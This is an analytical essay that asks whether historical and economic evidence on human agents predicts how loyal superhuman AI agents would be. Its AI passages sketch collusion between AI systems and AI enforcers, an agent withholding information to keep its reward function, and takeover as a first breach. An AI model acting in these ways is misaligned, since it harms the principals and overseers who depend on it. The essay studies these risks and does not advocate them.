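Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument that the range of human intelligence is tiny with evidence that computers have taken decades to go from mediocre to outstanding human performance. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. If the human range were tiny, we might expect programs to have crossed it much faster. However, these cases end in the early 2010s, and most are board games.

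Harmful mutations are one possible explanation. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if the brain's design were hard to improve. AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random part of a machine, which usually makes the machine worse but doesn't show how hard it was to build. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that human brains are nearly identical, while AI Impacts is right that people perform very differently. Performance seems the better measure for agency losses, because a principal's loss depends on what the agent can do more than on whether the agent's skill comes from talent or training.

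But AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside how far ability could extend above humans, which is the distance anyone extrapolating from human agents has to cover. In chess, the human record spans 2,000 rating points. An economist using a trend drawn from human players would have to extend it by 40% of that span to predict the behaviour of a program 800 points above the champion, and by five times the span for a program 10,000 points above him.

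*How Smart Are Humans?* sets out the common argument that intelligence far above the human level is possible. According to this argument, humans are so much smarter than animals that the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if humans were at the top of it. This is a good reason to expect that some higher intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how much higher. The post also describes a scenario in which AI does not become much more intelligent than people.

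### The agent's ability and the ability gap

The ability gap is how much more able the agent is than the principal. If a chess beginner hires the world champion to play for him, the gap is 2,000 rating points. The gap is the same if the champion hires a program rated 4800, but no human agent has ever been as able as that program.

History can therefore contain wide ability gaps even if human agents are all about equally able, because principals vary much more than agents do. Many patients know no medicine, and many clients couldn't read the contracts their lawyers draft for them. Henry VI became king of England at nine months old, and hereditary monarchy made smaller gaps routine. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* cites the economist Mancur Olson, who put the chance that a king's son is the most talented person for the job at close to zero. European elites mostly accepted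 hereditary rule because they feared a disputed succession more than a mediocre king.

These principals could also turn to other people about as able as their agents. The beginner can pay a second player, rated 2750, to check the champion's moves. Patients ask for second opinions, and shareholders hire auditors. The risk of harm may depend on the gap between the agent and the ablest person who can check him, which in the beginner's case is 50 points instead of 2,000. This would explain why people so often delegate across wide gaps without disaster. It would also make those gaps poor evidence about superhuman agents, since the champion can't find anyone able to check a program rated 4800.

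Second opinions have limits even among humans, because a patient who can't judge her first doctor can't judge the second either. They still help, since two doctors who have never met are unlikely to tell her the same lie. The champion could ask a different program to check the first one, but then he faces Carlsmith's worry that the two might cooperate against him.

### Child rulers and their regents

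In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson illustrates a wide gap in ability with a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or when all the candidates become more capable. He finds it even less obvious that maximally intelligent agents would leave the child as badly off as possible, and suspects the opposite.

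Malcolm IV of Scotland was twelve when he became king in 1153. The monk Ælred of Rievaulx commented that a king could sometimes rule better as a boy relying on counsel than as an older king relying on his own power. The historian Emily Joan Ward tells this story in History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, where she argues against the idea that child kings meant bad government.

Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of rulers who fared worse. Richard III deposed Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong's third example, the Guangxu Emperor of China, fits less well because he was 27 when Empress Dowager Cixi, his former regent, put him under house arrest.

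A reader objected that Armstrong had picked his cases from a list of deposed children, and that advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. The reader proposed comparing how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones. If the rates were similar, that would be some evidence that the ability gap doesn't make this kind of betrayal more likely. The same sorts of nobles and ministers served both groups, so the comparison would vary the gap while holding the agents' ability roughly constant, and therefore couldn't show what happens when agents become more capable.

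Oxford University Press' *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) says that political instability often resulted when a child who couldn't govern came to the throne. It gives the example of Henry III of England, who was nine in 1216 and whose regent, William Marshal, was in his seventies. Ward counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium who succeeded before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500, and says that their rule did not "inevitably" lead to instability. Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate of instability.

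### What the records of depositions allow

No published study appears to have made the comparison directly, although most of the necessary data exist. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, compiled records of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. By this definition, about a third were deposed. They treated a regent as the child monarch's servant, so they counted a deposition if the regent seized the crown, but not if the regent governed for ten years and then stepped aside.

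In a study mainly about rules of succession, Kokkonen and Sundell also estimated the effect of a monarch's age when he came to the throne. With other factors held constant, each additional year of age went with about a 2% higher risk of deposition at any given point in the reign. A monarch who succeeded at 30 would therefore have had about one and a half times the risk of one who succeeded at ten (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). They suggest that a young monarch could win the elite's loyalty because the elite could expect him to reward them for longer. However, the effect fell to about 1% a year and was no longer statistically significant when they used an older dataset's definition of deposition, which leaves out murders and nearly all deaths in civil war.

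This is weaker support for Hanson than it seems. In the model, each extra year of age multiplies the risk by the same amount, from infancy to old age. Most of these monarchs succeeded as adults, so the estimate may mainly reflect a difference between 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds. Children could have been in unusual danger without changing the estimate much. The model also uses each monarch's age at succession for the whole reign, so a king who succeeded at eight and lost his throne at forty counts as someone who succeeded young, even though he had ruled without a regent for years.

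A researcher could do better by comparing the years when a child was on the throne with the years of adult rule, but would probably detect only a fairly large effect. With 100 child rulers and 900 adults, a third of whom lost their thrones, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points.

The raw rates could also mislead, because monarchs succeeded youngest under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits, and were also safest under it. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, 16% of monarchs lost their thrones under primogeniture, compared with 49% where elites elected the monarch and 57% where the throne passed to the ruler's eldest brother. Suppose that 90% of child rulers and half of adult rulers succeeded under primogeniture, and that the risk of losing the throne was 16% under primogeniture and 50% elsewhere, whatever the ruler's age. Then 19% of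 the children and 33% of the adults would lose their thrones, even though youth itself made no difference.

Family has the opposite effect. Wang (2018) pooled Chinese and European monarchs and found that those with at least one son had half the risk of being deposed. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that relatives protected European monarchs against the elite. A child king has no sons, so he might be in more danger than an adult even if his regent were no abler than he was. Lists of monarchs also omit children who never reached the throne. After King Chlodomer of the Franks died in 524, his brothers murdered two of his young sons to stop the boys from claiming a share of power.

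### Evidence from China and from incapable kings

*Minor monarchs* (Xiong, 2024) is a more direct study of child rulers, using Chinese history, though it concerns the condition of the state and not depositions. It found that the reigns of child emperors coincided with dynastic crises, nomadic attacks, peasant revolts and falling fiscal capacity. Declining dynasties may have produced more child emperors, so Xiong also used cases where the previous emperor had died early of natural causes, and the findings held. But an early death could disrupt a government whatever the heir's age. The effects were stronger after administrative power shifted from the civil service to the emperor, roughly from the tenth century onwards.

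Xiong's results count against the idea that a wide ability gap is harmless, but they don't show that regents' disloyalty caused the harm. Regents may have quarrelled with one another, or nobody may have had the authority to make decisions. *Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025) uses data on Chinese child emperors and their regents, and finds that the emperors' reigns were more stable when the regent was a woman. Custom protected these women from purges and discouraged them from taking the throne. A regent who has little to fear when the emperor grows up has less reason to act against him first, so the regent's position mattered here rather than her ability.

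Such regents could still keep power for longer than they should have. *Women Rulers in Imperial China* (2013) describes Empress Liu, who denied any resemblance to Wu Zetian, the woman who had made herself emperor. But in the last year of her life, Liu wore the emperor's robes to perform a sacrifice. The emperor for whom she ruled was by then in his early twenties. Because he was not deposed, a count of depositions would not include his loss of power.

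The gap in ability can also be wide because an adult ruler is incapable. In *History's Masters* (2025), Ottinger and Voigtländer studied how European monarchs' ability affected their states. Their sample covered 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800 (NBER, *Do Leaders Matter?*). Of these, 124 were rated clearly incapable, 120 clearly capable and 87 neither (UCLA Anderson Review). States performed better under capable monarchs, who tended to gain territory.

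Success might have made a king look capable in hindsight, so Ottinger and Voigtländer looked for differences in ability that didn't depend on how well the state was doing. Royal families often married relatives, and the children of closely related parents tended to be less able but inherited the throne anyway. When they predicted ability from how closely the parents were related, they again found that a monarch's ability had a sizeable effect on how well the state did, but no effect where a parliament checked the monarch's power.

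An incapable king presumably had much the same choice of ministers as a capable one, so the gap in ability between him and his ministers was wider, and his state did worse. But the study doesn't measure the ministers' ability or loyalty, and the state would also have done worse if perfectly loyal ministers had carried out the king's bad decisions. Hanson's claim is also about a different case, in which the gap widens because the principal gets abler agents. The principal then benefits from their greater skill.

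### Are organisations superhuman agents?

If a company counts as a single agent, people have delegated to superhuman agents for centuries. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner, which no individual could do alone. A depositor leaves her savings with a bank whose staff know far more about lending than she does, and she usually gets her money back. Cases like these support Hanson's comparison of AI systems with large organisations.

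His comparison works best for tasks that many people can share. A firm with 10,000 lawyers can read 10,000 contracts in the time one lawyer needs for one. AI systems could also surpass humans by working faster and running as many copies, which is roughly what Christiano's comparison with 100 billion employees describes. For such systems, a bank or a government ministry is a better precedent than a medieval regent.

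Adding people helps much less when a task depends on an idea that none of them would have. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A thousand thirteenth-century craftsmen working together would not have designed Yudkowsky's air conditioner, because none of them knew the physics. An AI system that could find such ideas would be superhuman in a way that no company has been.

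Organisations are also worse at betraying their principals than their size suggests, because their members have interests of their own. Suppose a fraud at the bank requires 30 employees to keep quiet, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all 30 keep quiet is 21%. If the 30 were copies of one AI system that always made the same choice, the chance would be 95%. A human employee can also explain his part of the fraud to an auditor or a court in terms they understand.

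*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that people rank narrow AI below humans on a single scale of intelligence because it can do so few things, even when it outperforms humans at its particular task. Organisations are just as hard to rank on a single scale. An aircraft manufacturer is better than any individual at building airliners, but it may take years to abandon a bad design that one engineer could reject in an afternoon. The manufacturer's record is useful evidence about agents that do far more work than a person could, but much weaker evidence about agents that think of things no person would.

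## Whether abler human agents cost their principals more

Hanson wrote that, in human experience, smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents. Agency losses are hard to measure directly, because nobody can observe what a loyal agent of the same ability would have delivered. Researchers therefore look for possible signs of disloyalty, mostly in company accounts. Managers prepare these accounts for shareholders, who have few other ways of checking what managers have done.

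### Efficient managers and accurate accounts

In *Managerial Ability and Earnings Quality*, Demerjian, Lev and colleagues (2013) studied up to 78,423 yearly records of American companies from 1989 to 2009. They had no intelligence tests, so they measured managers' ability by how much their company sold per dollar of resources, compared with the most efficient companies in its industry. Suppose the best company sells $2 per dollar of resources and another sells $1.50. The second company has an efficiency of 0.75. If a company of its size, age and market share would normally reach 0.70, the researchers credit the extra 0.05 to its management team. This score averaged 0.20 for teams in the top fifth of their industry and −0.18 for those in the bottom fifth.

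The score does seem to measure something about managers. In the earlier work that introduced it, share prices fell when high-scoring chief executives announced that they were leaving, and companies improved after hiring a chief executive with a higher score than the last one.

Abler teams produced more accurate accounts on most measures. About 13% of companies had to restate (correct) their published accounts within three years, with a rate of 14% for the bottom fifth of teams and 12% for the top fifth. With other features of the company held constant, teams in the highest tenth of ability were about 2.4 percentage points less likely to have a restatement than those in the lowest tenth. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years. Abler teams were also better at predicting which customers wouldn't pay. In 838 records from three industries,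 their errors were smaller by about 1% of sales, which is as large as the average error.

However, a mistake in the accounts isn't disloyalty. Demerjian and colleagues divided restatements between 2003 and 2006 into those caused by poor judgements and estimates, and all others, including those caused by manipulation. Abler teams had fewer restatements due to poor judgement, but ability had no clear relation to the others. Manipulation is much closer to agency loss than misjudgement is, so the main result is weak evidence about loyalty. The researchers also excluded cases where the regulator had taken action, because those tend to involve fraud.

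Some manipulation never leads to a restatement. Demerjian and colleagues expect an able manager who manipulates the accounts to do it well. He might bring next year's sales forward only when he knows that next year will be good enough to cover the gap, so nobody has to correct the accounts later.

Another problem with using efficiency to measure ability is that disloyalty can lower a manager's score, which makes able managers look more loyal than they are. Suppose two equally talented managers each make $150 million of sales from $100 million of resources, but one also charges the company $20 million for private jets and jobs for his friends. His company now appears to need $120 million of resources for the same sales. If the best company in the industry sells $2 per dollar of resources, his company's efficiency falls from 0.75 to 0.63, and he counts as less able. A manager who exaggerates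 his sales raises his score instead, which makes able managers look less loyal than they are.

### When abler managers smooth profits

Managers can also use their skill to control what shareholders see. A company that earned $10 million, $2 million and $9 million in three successive years might report something closer to $7 million each year. This practice, called smoothing, takes skill because the manager has to forecast the later years correctly. He can adjust accounting estimates or change how he runs the business, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward or by cutting research. Such changes to the business can cost the owners money. In one survey, 78% of executives said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings.

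Demerjian, Lewis-Western and McVay (2017), in *How Does Intentional Earnings Smoothing Vary With Managerial Ability?*, tested whether abler managers smooth earnings more. They applied the same efficiency score to 13,153 yearly records from 3,523 companies between 1995 and 2013. A team counted as highly able if it scored in the top quarter of its industry for two years running. They measured smoothing by combining four signs: unusual accounting adjustments, unusual cash flow, overproduction and unusual cuts in spending.

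Highly able management teams smoothed profits significantly more than others, and their smoothing was associated with better operating performance afterwards. They smoothed more when the company was close to breaching loan conditions, and when the chief executive was 45 or younger and still building a reputation. Demerjian and colleagues found no sign that able managers smoothed profits to trade on inside information or take more perks. They conclude that the managers acted partly for the shareholders' benefit and partly for their own reputations.

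In related research, smoothing helped companies avoid only spurious breaches of their loan conditions. It did not delay breaches caused by a real decline in performance, so lenders do not seem to have lost the protection those conditions exist to give them.

The evidence against self-dealing is weaker than the evidence of smoothing. The researchers couldn't observe perks directly, so they looked at companies with a class of shares that carries extra votes, where outside shareholders have less power to stop managers from taking perks. They also left out 9,215 records, about 40% of those otherwise usable, because the company had changed its chief executive or finance chief within the three years they were examining. This kept each team's ability matched to its own accounts, but it also removed any manager whom the owners caught and dismissed during that time.

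The smoothing study is the clearest sign in this research that ability changes how agents treat their principals. Abler managers do more to shape what shareholders see, but this doesn't seem to have hurt the shareholders. Hanson could fairly cite this as support for his view. A pessimist could reply that the same skill would be dangerous in an agent who wanted something the shareholders didn't.

Cheung, Naidu and colleagues (2017) found in *Valuing talent* that more freedom from owners helped able managers improve the company's results further, but only when somebody closely monitored how they used it. The researchers attribute this to able managers' incentive to seek rents, which monitoring curbs.

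Suppose that more freedom lets an able manager add $10 million to the company's value. If he takes all of it when nobody is watching and $3 million when somebody is, the owners gain nothing in the first case and $7 million in the second. The unwatched manager causes a large agency loss, but the owners are no worse off than if they had never given him the freedom. The finding of Cheung and colleagues fits this example, but it would also fit if the people monitoring the manager gave him good advice, so results alone don't show that he would have taken the money.

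### Swedish chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used a measure of ability that later disloyalty couldn't distort. For decades, the Swedish military tested nearly every man in the country at 18 on reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The data cover 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010.

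Adams and colleagues combined the cognitive score, the psychologists' rating and the men's height, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The psychologists' rating got 58% of the weight, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 5% of men on the combined measure, but only in the top 17% on cognitive ability alone.

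Pay rose steadily with all three traits. Among chief executives of companies of every size, one standard deviation more of cognitive ability was associated with about 13% more pay, and this percentage was similar across nearly the whole scale. When Adams and colleagues compared chief executives of companies of the same size, the difference fell to about 7%, because abler men tended to run larger companies. The traits explained only a small part of what chief executives earned. Those at large companies earned about 12 times as much as ordinary men, and nearly ten times as much after adjustment for the traits.

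This doesn't mean that abler chiefs cost their owners more in the sense that matters here, because shareholders would have to pay even a perfectly loyal chief enough to keep him from working for someone else. A chief's rent is what he earns above his next best offer. If he earns $1 million, his rent is about $50,000 if that offer is a similar job at $950,000, but about $700,000 if it is a job at $300,000. The tax records don't contain the offers he turned down. Economists disagree about whether high pay shows that chiefs exploit their position or that companies compete for rare talent, and pay that rises with ability is compatible with both. Pay also excludes whatever a chief wastes or steals.

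The study's evidence on company performance is more relevant to the question. Adams and colleagues followed 1,678 chief executives who had run at least two companies, and estimated how much each man changed his companies' operating return on assets. Those with higher cognitive ability did slightly worse, with each additional standard deviation of ability associated with a return about 0.8 percentage points lower. The average return was 9.5%. When the researchers required at least six years of records per man instead of four, the difference shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. As a possible explanation, they suggest that companies in trouble may look for abler chief executives.

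The lower returns may also have been due to chance. The study tested three traits against six outcomes, and three of the 18 results were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The lower returns are therefore only weak evidence that clever agents take more for themselves.

The Swedish scores also help correct for range restriction, because they show how much less ability varies among chief executives than among men in general. The standard deviation of cognitive scores was 1.93 points among all men and 1.21 among large-company chiefs, so the ratio U in the correction formula is 1.6. Among chiefs of companies with assets between $13 million and $130 million, the standard deviation was 1.48 points, which makes U about 1.3. The smaller ratio probably suits the American study of restatements better, because the median company in that study had assets of about $85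 million.

In that study, the correlation between ability and restatements was −0.02. If the American managers' scores vary as little as the Swedish ones, the correlation for the whole population would be about −0.026 with a U of 1.3, and −0.032 with a U of 1.6. Treating an efficiency score like a cognitive test is a guess, but it makes little difference here because U would have to be about 16 to bring the correlation to −0.30. So the relation isn't weak merely because managers are more alike than other people. Noise in the measure of ability could still make the relation look weaker than it is, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

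### Do the Swedish data tell us anything about AI?

In an essay about the risks of AI, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman cited data showing that Swedish chief executives are cleverer than average but not the cleverest people in the country. They took this as evidence that, beyond some point, extra intelligence gives little advantage in leading organisations or making long-term plans. If that also holds for machines, a superhuman AI agent might be far better than people at technical work without being much better at taking power from its principals.

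One reader replied that almost nothing follows from the data, and gave several reasons. Competent chief executives are quite clever, if not at the extreme. There are many kinds of cognitive ability, and someone outstanding at one is often merely good at another. Experience matters a lot, and companies don't always choose the chief executive who would perform best. The reader thought that chief executives' high pay and ability to move between companies, if anything, suggested that cognitive ability matters a great deal.

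The figures published by Adams and colleagues support the reader on one point. The table compares how all the men and the 148 large-company chiefs scored on the military's nine-point scale. In each row, the last column divides the share of chiefs by the share of all men, so 1 means an average chance of leading a large company.

| Cognitive score at 18 | Share of all men | Share of large-company chiefs | Relative chance |
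|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 35.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 7.4% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 17.3% | 23.0% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 13.0% | 30.4% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 2.7 |
| 9 | 4.2% | 16.9% | 4.0 |

Most chief executives scored below 8 for intelligence because most men did, but a man's chance of becoming one rose with his score all the way up the scale. The table doesn't prove that intelligence was the cause, because the cleverest men may have had other advantages, such as better ratings from the psychologists. Still, the absence of geniuses from the boardroom is poor evidence that genius is useless there, since there are very few geniuses and some of them prefer other careers, such as physics.

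Another reader objected, much as Yudkowsky might, that differences between people may be tiny compared with those between people and machines. A co-author replied that they couldn't rule out some "phase transition" at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, but that the essay gave reasons not to expect one. We can't test those reasons with the Swedish data. The dispute is also about what clever agents can achieve, and a very capable agent might still be loyal.

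### Principals choose their agents and their precautions

Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't settle whether abler agents are worse, because principals don't supervise all agents alike. Suppose that, under ordinary supervision, an average manager would cost his owners 5% of the possible yield and an able one 8%. The owners know this, so they spend an extra 1% of the yield on auditing the able managers, which cuts the loss to 4%. A researcher who counted only what the managers took would conclude that abler managers cost less. If she added the cost of the extra audits, as Jensen and Meckling would, she would find 5% for both groups and conclude that ability makes no difference.

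Both of her conclusions would accurately describe how the owners fared, but she couldn't use either to predict what an abler agent would do if nobody knew how to audit it. For that, she would need the rise from 5% to 8%, which is missing from the records because of the owners' precautions. The finding of Cheung and colleagues suggests that this problem arises in practice, since the benefit of giving able managers freedom depended on how closely somebody was watching them.

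Principals may also trust abler agents with more money. An average manager who loses 5% of a $1 million budget costs the owners $50,000. An abler manager who loses only 2% of a $10 million budget costs them $200,000, four times as much, despite losing a smaller share.

Hiring decisions can also distort the comparison. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of candidate: able and honest, able and dishonest, average and honest, average and dishonest. Owners can roughly judge both qualities and will accept one fault but not two, so they reject only the candidates who are both average and dishonest. Half of the able employees they hire are then dishonest, and none of the average ones are. A researcher who studied these employees would find that the able ones were more often dishonest, although ability and honesty were unrelated among the candidates.

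The accounting research shows signs of such sorting. On one of the four measures that Demerjian and colleagues used in 2013, abler managers at first appeared to produce worse accounts. The measure compares a company's accruals, which are amounts it has recorded but not yet received or paid, with the cash that eventually changes hands. Earlier researchers had found something similar and suggested that companies in unpredictable businesses, whose accruals are hard to estimate, hire abler managers. Demerjian and colleagues then made a sensible adjustment, allowing the expected link between accruals and cash to differ between companies, for instance according to how often they had made losses. With that change the result reversed, and abler managers appeared to produce better accounts.

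Principals' precautions and hiring choices can hide a real link between agents' ability and their cost, or create a false one. A fairer test would assign agents of different ability to principals at random and give them the same job, freedom and supervision, but shareholders have little reason to run their companies that way.

Criminal convictions and professional discipline would measure disloyalty more directly than restatements do, but they include only the offenders who get caught. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 average accountants steal from their clients and half of them get caught, while 60 of every 1,000 abler accountants steal and only a quarter of them get caught. The records would show 20 convictions per 1,000 average accountants and 15 per 1,000 abler ones, so convictions would fall with ability even though theft rose.

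Opportunity distorts these records in the other direction. A man has to become a lawyer before he can steal from a client's trust account, and the Swedish lawyers in Adams and colleagues' data had scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test at 18. Dishonest lawyers would therefore probably be cleverer than most people even if intelligence had no effect on honesty. A useful study would have to compare lawyers with other lawyers and estimate how many of the cleverer ones had been dishonest without being caught.

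## Shared institutions and mortality

A lawyer who steals from a client risks prison, his licence and his good name, however clever he is. Most human agents face restraints like these, whatever their ability:

- Courts can make the agent pay damages or send him to prison.
- People hear how he behaved and may refuse to hire him or trade with him.
- He needs help. A treasurer who wants to empty the treasury has to find guards who will look away and a banker who will accept the money.
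- He has a body to lock up and property to seize.
- He will grow old and die, so he can enjoy what he takes for a few decades at most.

Each of these restraints affects a different variable in the earlier inequality for betrayal, qG − (1 − q)P > V. Prison raises P, the agent's loss if he fails. The need for accomplices lowers q, his chance of success. A good reputation raises V, the value of staying loyal, because it brings future work. A short life limits G, the gain from a successful betrayal.

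Courts have less effect on agents that are better at evading them, because the expected punishment is smaller. If an agent has probability q of escaping a punishment of size P, its expected punishment is (1 − q)P. With P = 200, this is 100 for an agent with a 50% chance of escaping, but only 2 for one with a 99% chance.

### Armstrong's argument about institutions

Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson depends on these restraints. If economists find modest losses because institutions punish the worst behaviour, we can learn little from their findings about agents nobody can punish. Armstrong added that betrayal is still common in politics, though less deadly than it was, and that some fraudsters escape punishment even in business.

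He concluded that most of the economic literature becomes irrelevant if neither institutions nor rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position. He doubted that people could count on institutions to do so, but said the question needed a separate study. One reader added that the institutions restraining human agents developed slowly, in response to failures, and that people may have less time to develop similar ones for AI.

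Carlier and Davidson agreed that most principal-agent models assume enforceable contracts, and that the assumption would fail if AI systems quickly became too powerful for the police and the army. But they thought it could hold while AI systems were about as capable as people, or if people used powerful AI systems to enforce contracts with other AI systems. They also argued, crediting Ben Garfinkel, that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI agents, they would soon notice and stop using the agents. Contracts should therefore be enforceable wherever people still use AI agents.

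Using AI systems as enforcers again raises Carlsmith's worry that the enforcers might cooperate with the systems they police. Garfinkel's argument works best for small, frequent breaches. A shopkeeper whose AI agent keeps overpaying suppliers will probably replace it within months. But if the first serious breach is a takeover, nobody will be able to stop using the agent afterwards. A commenter on the review also objected that the argument partly assumes what is in dispute.

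People might also keep using agents they know they can't fully bind. Suppose an agent saves a company 10 a year but has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that costs the company 200 and everyone else 5,000. The company keeps the agent because its own expected loss is only 2 a year, even though the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 52 a year.

Some contracts need no court because both sides gain from continuing to deal with each other. Carlier and Davidson doubted that this incentive would restrain AI agents powerful enough to ignore the police. Such an agent could instead use copies of itself, coerce people or work with other AI systems.

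### Setting an agent's motives directly

Another commenter thought Armstrong was wrong to worry about contracts at all. Developers would set an AI agent's motives directly, just as people write a computer program rather than hire it and hope it keeps a bargain. On this view, the "contract" is just a metaphor for those motives, and no court has to enforce it because the agent acts on them anyway and has reason to preserve them. Carlier and Davidson's side replied that legal contracts and motives both matter. In an economic model, the motives would be the agent's preferences, and enforcement would be a separate assumption.

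The objection is right about an agent whose developers have given it exactly the motives they intended. A perfectly loyal agent gains nothing from betrayal, so nobody needs to punish it. But if the developers make a mistake, the agent's tendency to preserve its motives makes the mistake harder to correct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot that expects a human to rewrite its reward function, the rule that scores its actions, might withhold information from the human to keep the current one.

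An employer can go to court if an employee robs her, even though she can't set his motives. A developer can try to set an AI agent's motives but may have little other protection if the attempt fails, so enforcement matters most when the developer has made a mistake in setting them.

### Rulers without a court to protect them

Rulers are the clearest cases of principals whose agents had weapons and no strong court above them. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) reports that 43 of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius died violently, including by suicide and in battle against foreign enemies. Live Science's *The Weird Reason Roman Emperors Were Assassinated* reports that assassins killed about 20% of Rome's 82 emperors while they were in power. The killers were sometimes people employed to protect or serve the emperor. According to MagellanTV's *Hazardous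 Duty*, members of Caligula's guard murdered him, and court officials murdered Domitian.

To test Armstrong's argument, we need to know what made betrayal more or less common among agents of similar ability. Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, found that lower rainfall along the empire's north-eastern frontier predicted more assassinations. They suggest that troops who relied on local food went hungry and mutinied, which weakened the emperor's support. Drought makes loyalty less rewarding without making soldiers more capable.

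Ramos and colleagues also found that emperors who inherited the throne tended to last longer than those who seized it or came to power in other ways. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it may have arisen because heirs took over in calmer times. An emperor's birthplace made no clear difference to how long he lasted.

The risk fell in the later empire, ruled from Constantinople. The data imply that about 31% of its 106 emperors died violently, compared with 62% of the earlier 69. Ramos and colleagues suggest that a stronger administration helped, but so did geography, which made the eastern empire harder to attack. The comparison also makes the later empire look safer than it was, because it leaves out emperors whom rivals blinded or sent to monasteries.

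European rulers became much safer over the following centuries. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, cited by Kokkonen and Sundell, found that the murder rate fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. For a king who would otherwise have reigned for 20 years, the risk of murder fell from about 20% to 4%. Eighteenth-century courtiers were presumably no less capable than eleventh-century ones. Eisner noted that the decline seemed to coincide with the spread of formal rules of primogeniture, though much else changed over those 700 years.

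Dictators still have reason to fear their own agents. Kokkonen and Sundell also cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally. Members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those removals.

### Slave soldiers who took the throne

Many Muslim sultans tried to secure loyal armies by importing slaves from non-Muslim lands and training them as soldiers, known as mamluks. An imported boy had no local family or estate, so he depended on his master and had nobody else to serve. His master could also shape his upbringing. Raising soldiers this way is about as close as a human principal has come to setting an agent's motives directly.

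In Egypt the mamluks took the throne in 1250 and held it until 1517. *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate* (Humphreys, 2005) calls their state "a truly Hobbesian world". Only two of the first thirteen sultans in its earlier, Bahri period consolidated their power and escaped both deposition and assassination. Dependence on a master had not made the soldiers permanently loyal, and once they controlled the army, no other group was strong enough to restrain them.

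The murder of Sultan Qutuz in 1260 shows that weak institutions can also harm agents. Some of the officers who killed him wanted revenge for a commander he had murdered. Others had expected governorships and rewards that he promised before the battle of Ayn Jalut but didn't deliver. No court could make a sultan keep his word. A principal's promises do little to raise V if the agent can't rely on them.

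*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) found that rulers in western Europe and the Islamic world lasted about equally long in the eighth century, but that Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim rulers. The paper attributes this to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on feudal lords for troops, and the limits these lords placed on royal power were associated with greater stability. Sultans with slave armies had less need to bargain with local notables.

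Chinese history complicates this explanation. According to Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, Chinese emperors had no representative institutions but stayed in power as long as European monarchs. Emperors could choose among their sons, and fewer than half of those who relied on hereditary succession passed the throne to the eldest. Political Science Now's *Why Some Old Eurasian Societies Developed Strong Governments and Others Didn't* links succession from father to son with a lower risk of overthrow. Historians and political scientists may therefore disagree about which institutions protected rulers, but the large differences between societies support Armstrong's claim that institutions matter.

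These cases show that agents of ordinary ability can inflict a total loss when they control an army and have little to fear, not that abler agents are more dangerous. Hanson can reply that AI agents will work in societies with much better institutions than medieval Egypt's, but those institutions would have to constrain AI agents too.

### Employees beyond the reach of London

The English East India Company's directors in London were about six months by sea from their employees in Asia, so an order and its reply took roughly a year. Even when the directors heard about misconduct, they could find it awkward to punish. In the early seventeenth century, an employee named Lesk was accused of serious misbehaviour and appealed to the public. The directors then had to consider that punishing him might expose what other employees were doing in Asia.

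Many employees of the English East India Company also used its resources to trade for themselves. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that this private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made their contracts work. She argues that salaries, and the bonds employees gave as security before they started, served little purpose.

An invented example shows how private trade could keep employees loyal. Suppose an employee can steal goods worth 500, and no court can punish him. His salary is 1 a year, and his discount factor is 0.9, so he values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. His salary for as long as he keeps the job is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. He will steal if his chance of getting away with it is above 2%. A bond of 20 that he forfeits if caught raises this threshold only to about 6%. If he earns another 30 a year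 from private trade instead of posting a bond, the job is worth 310 and the threshold is 62%.

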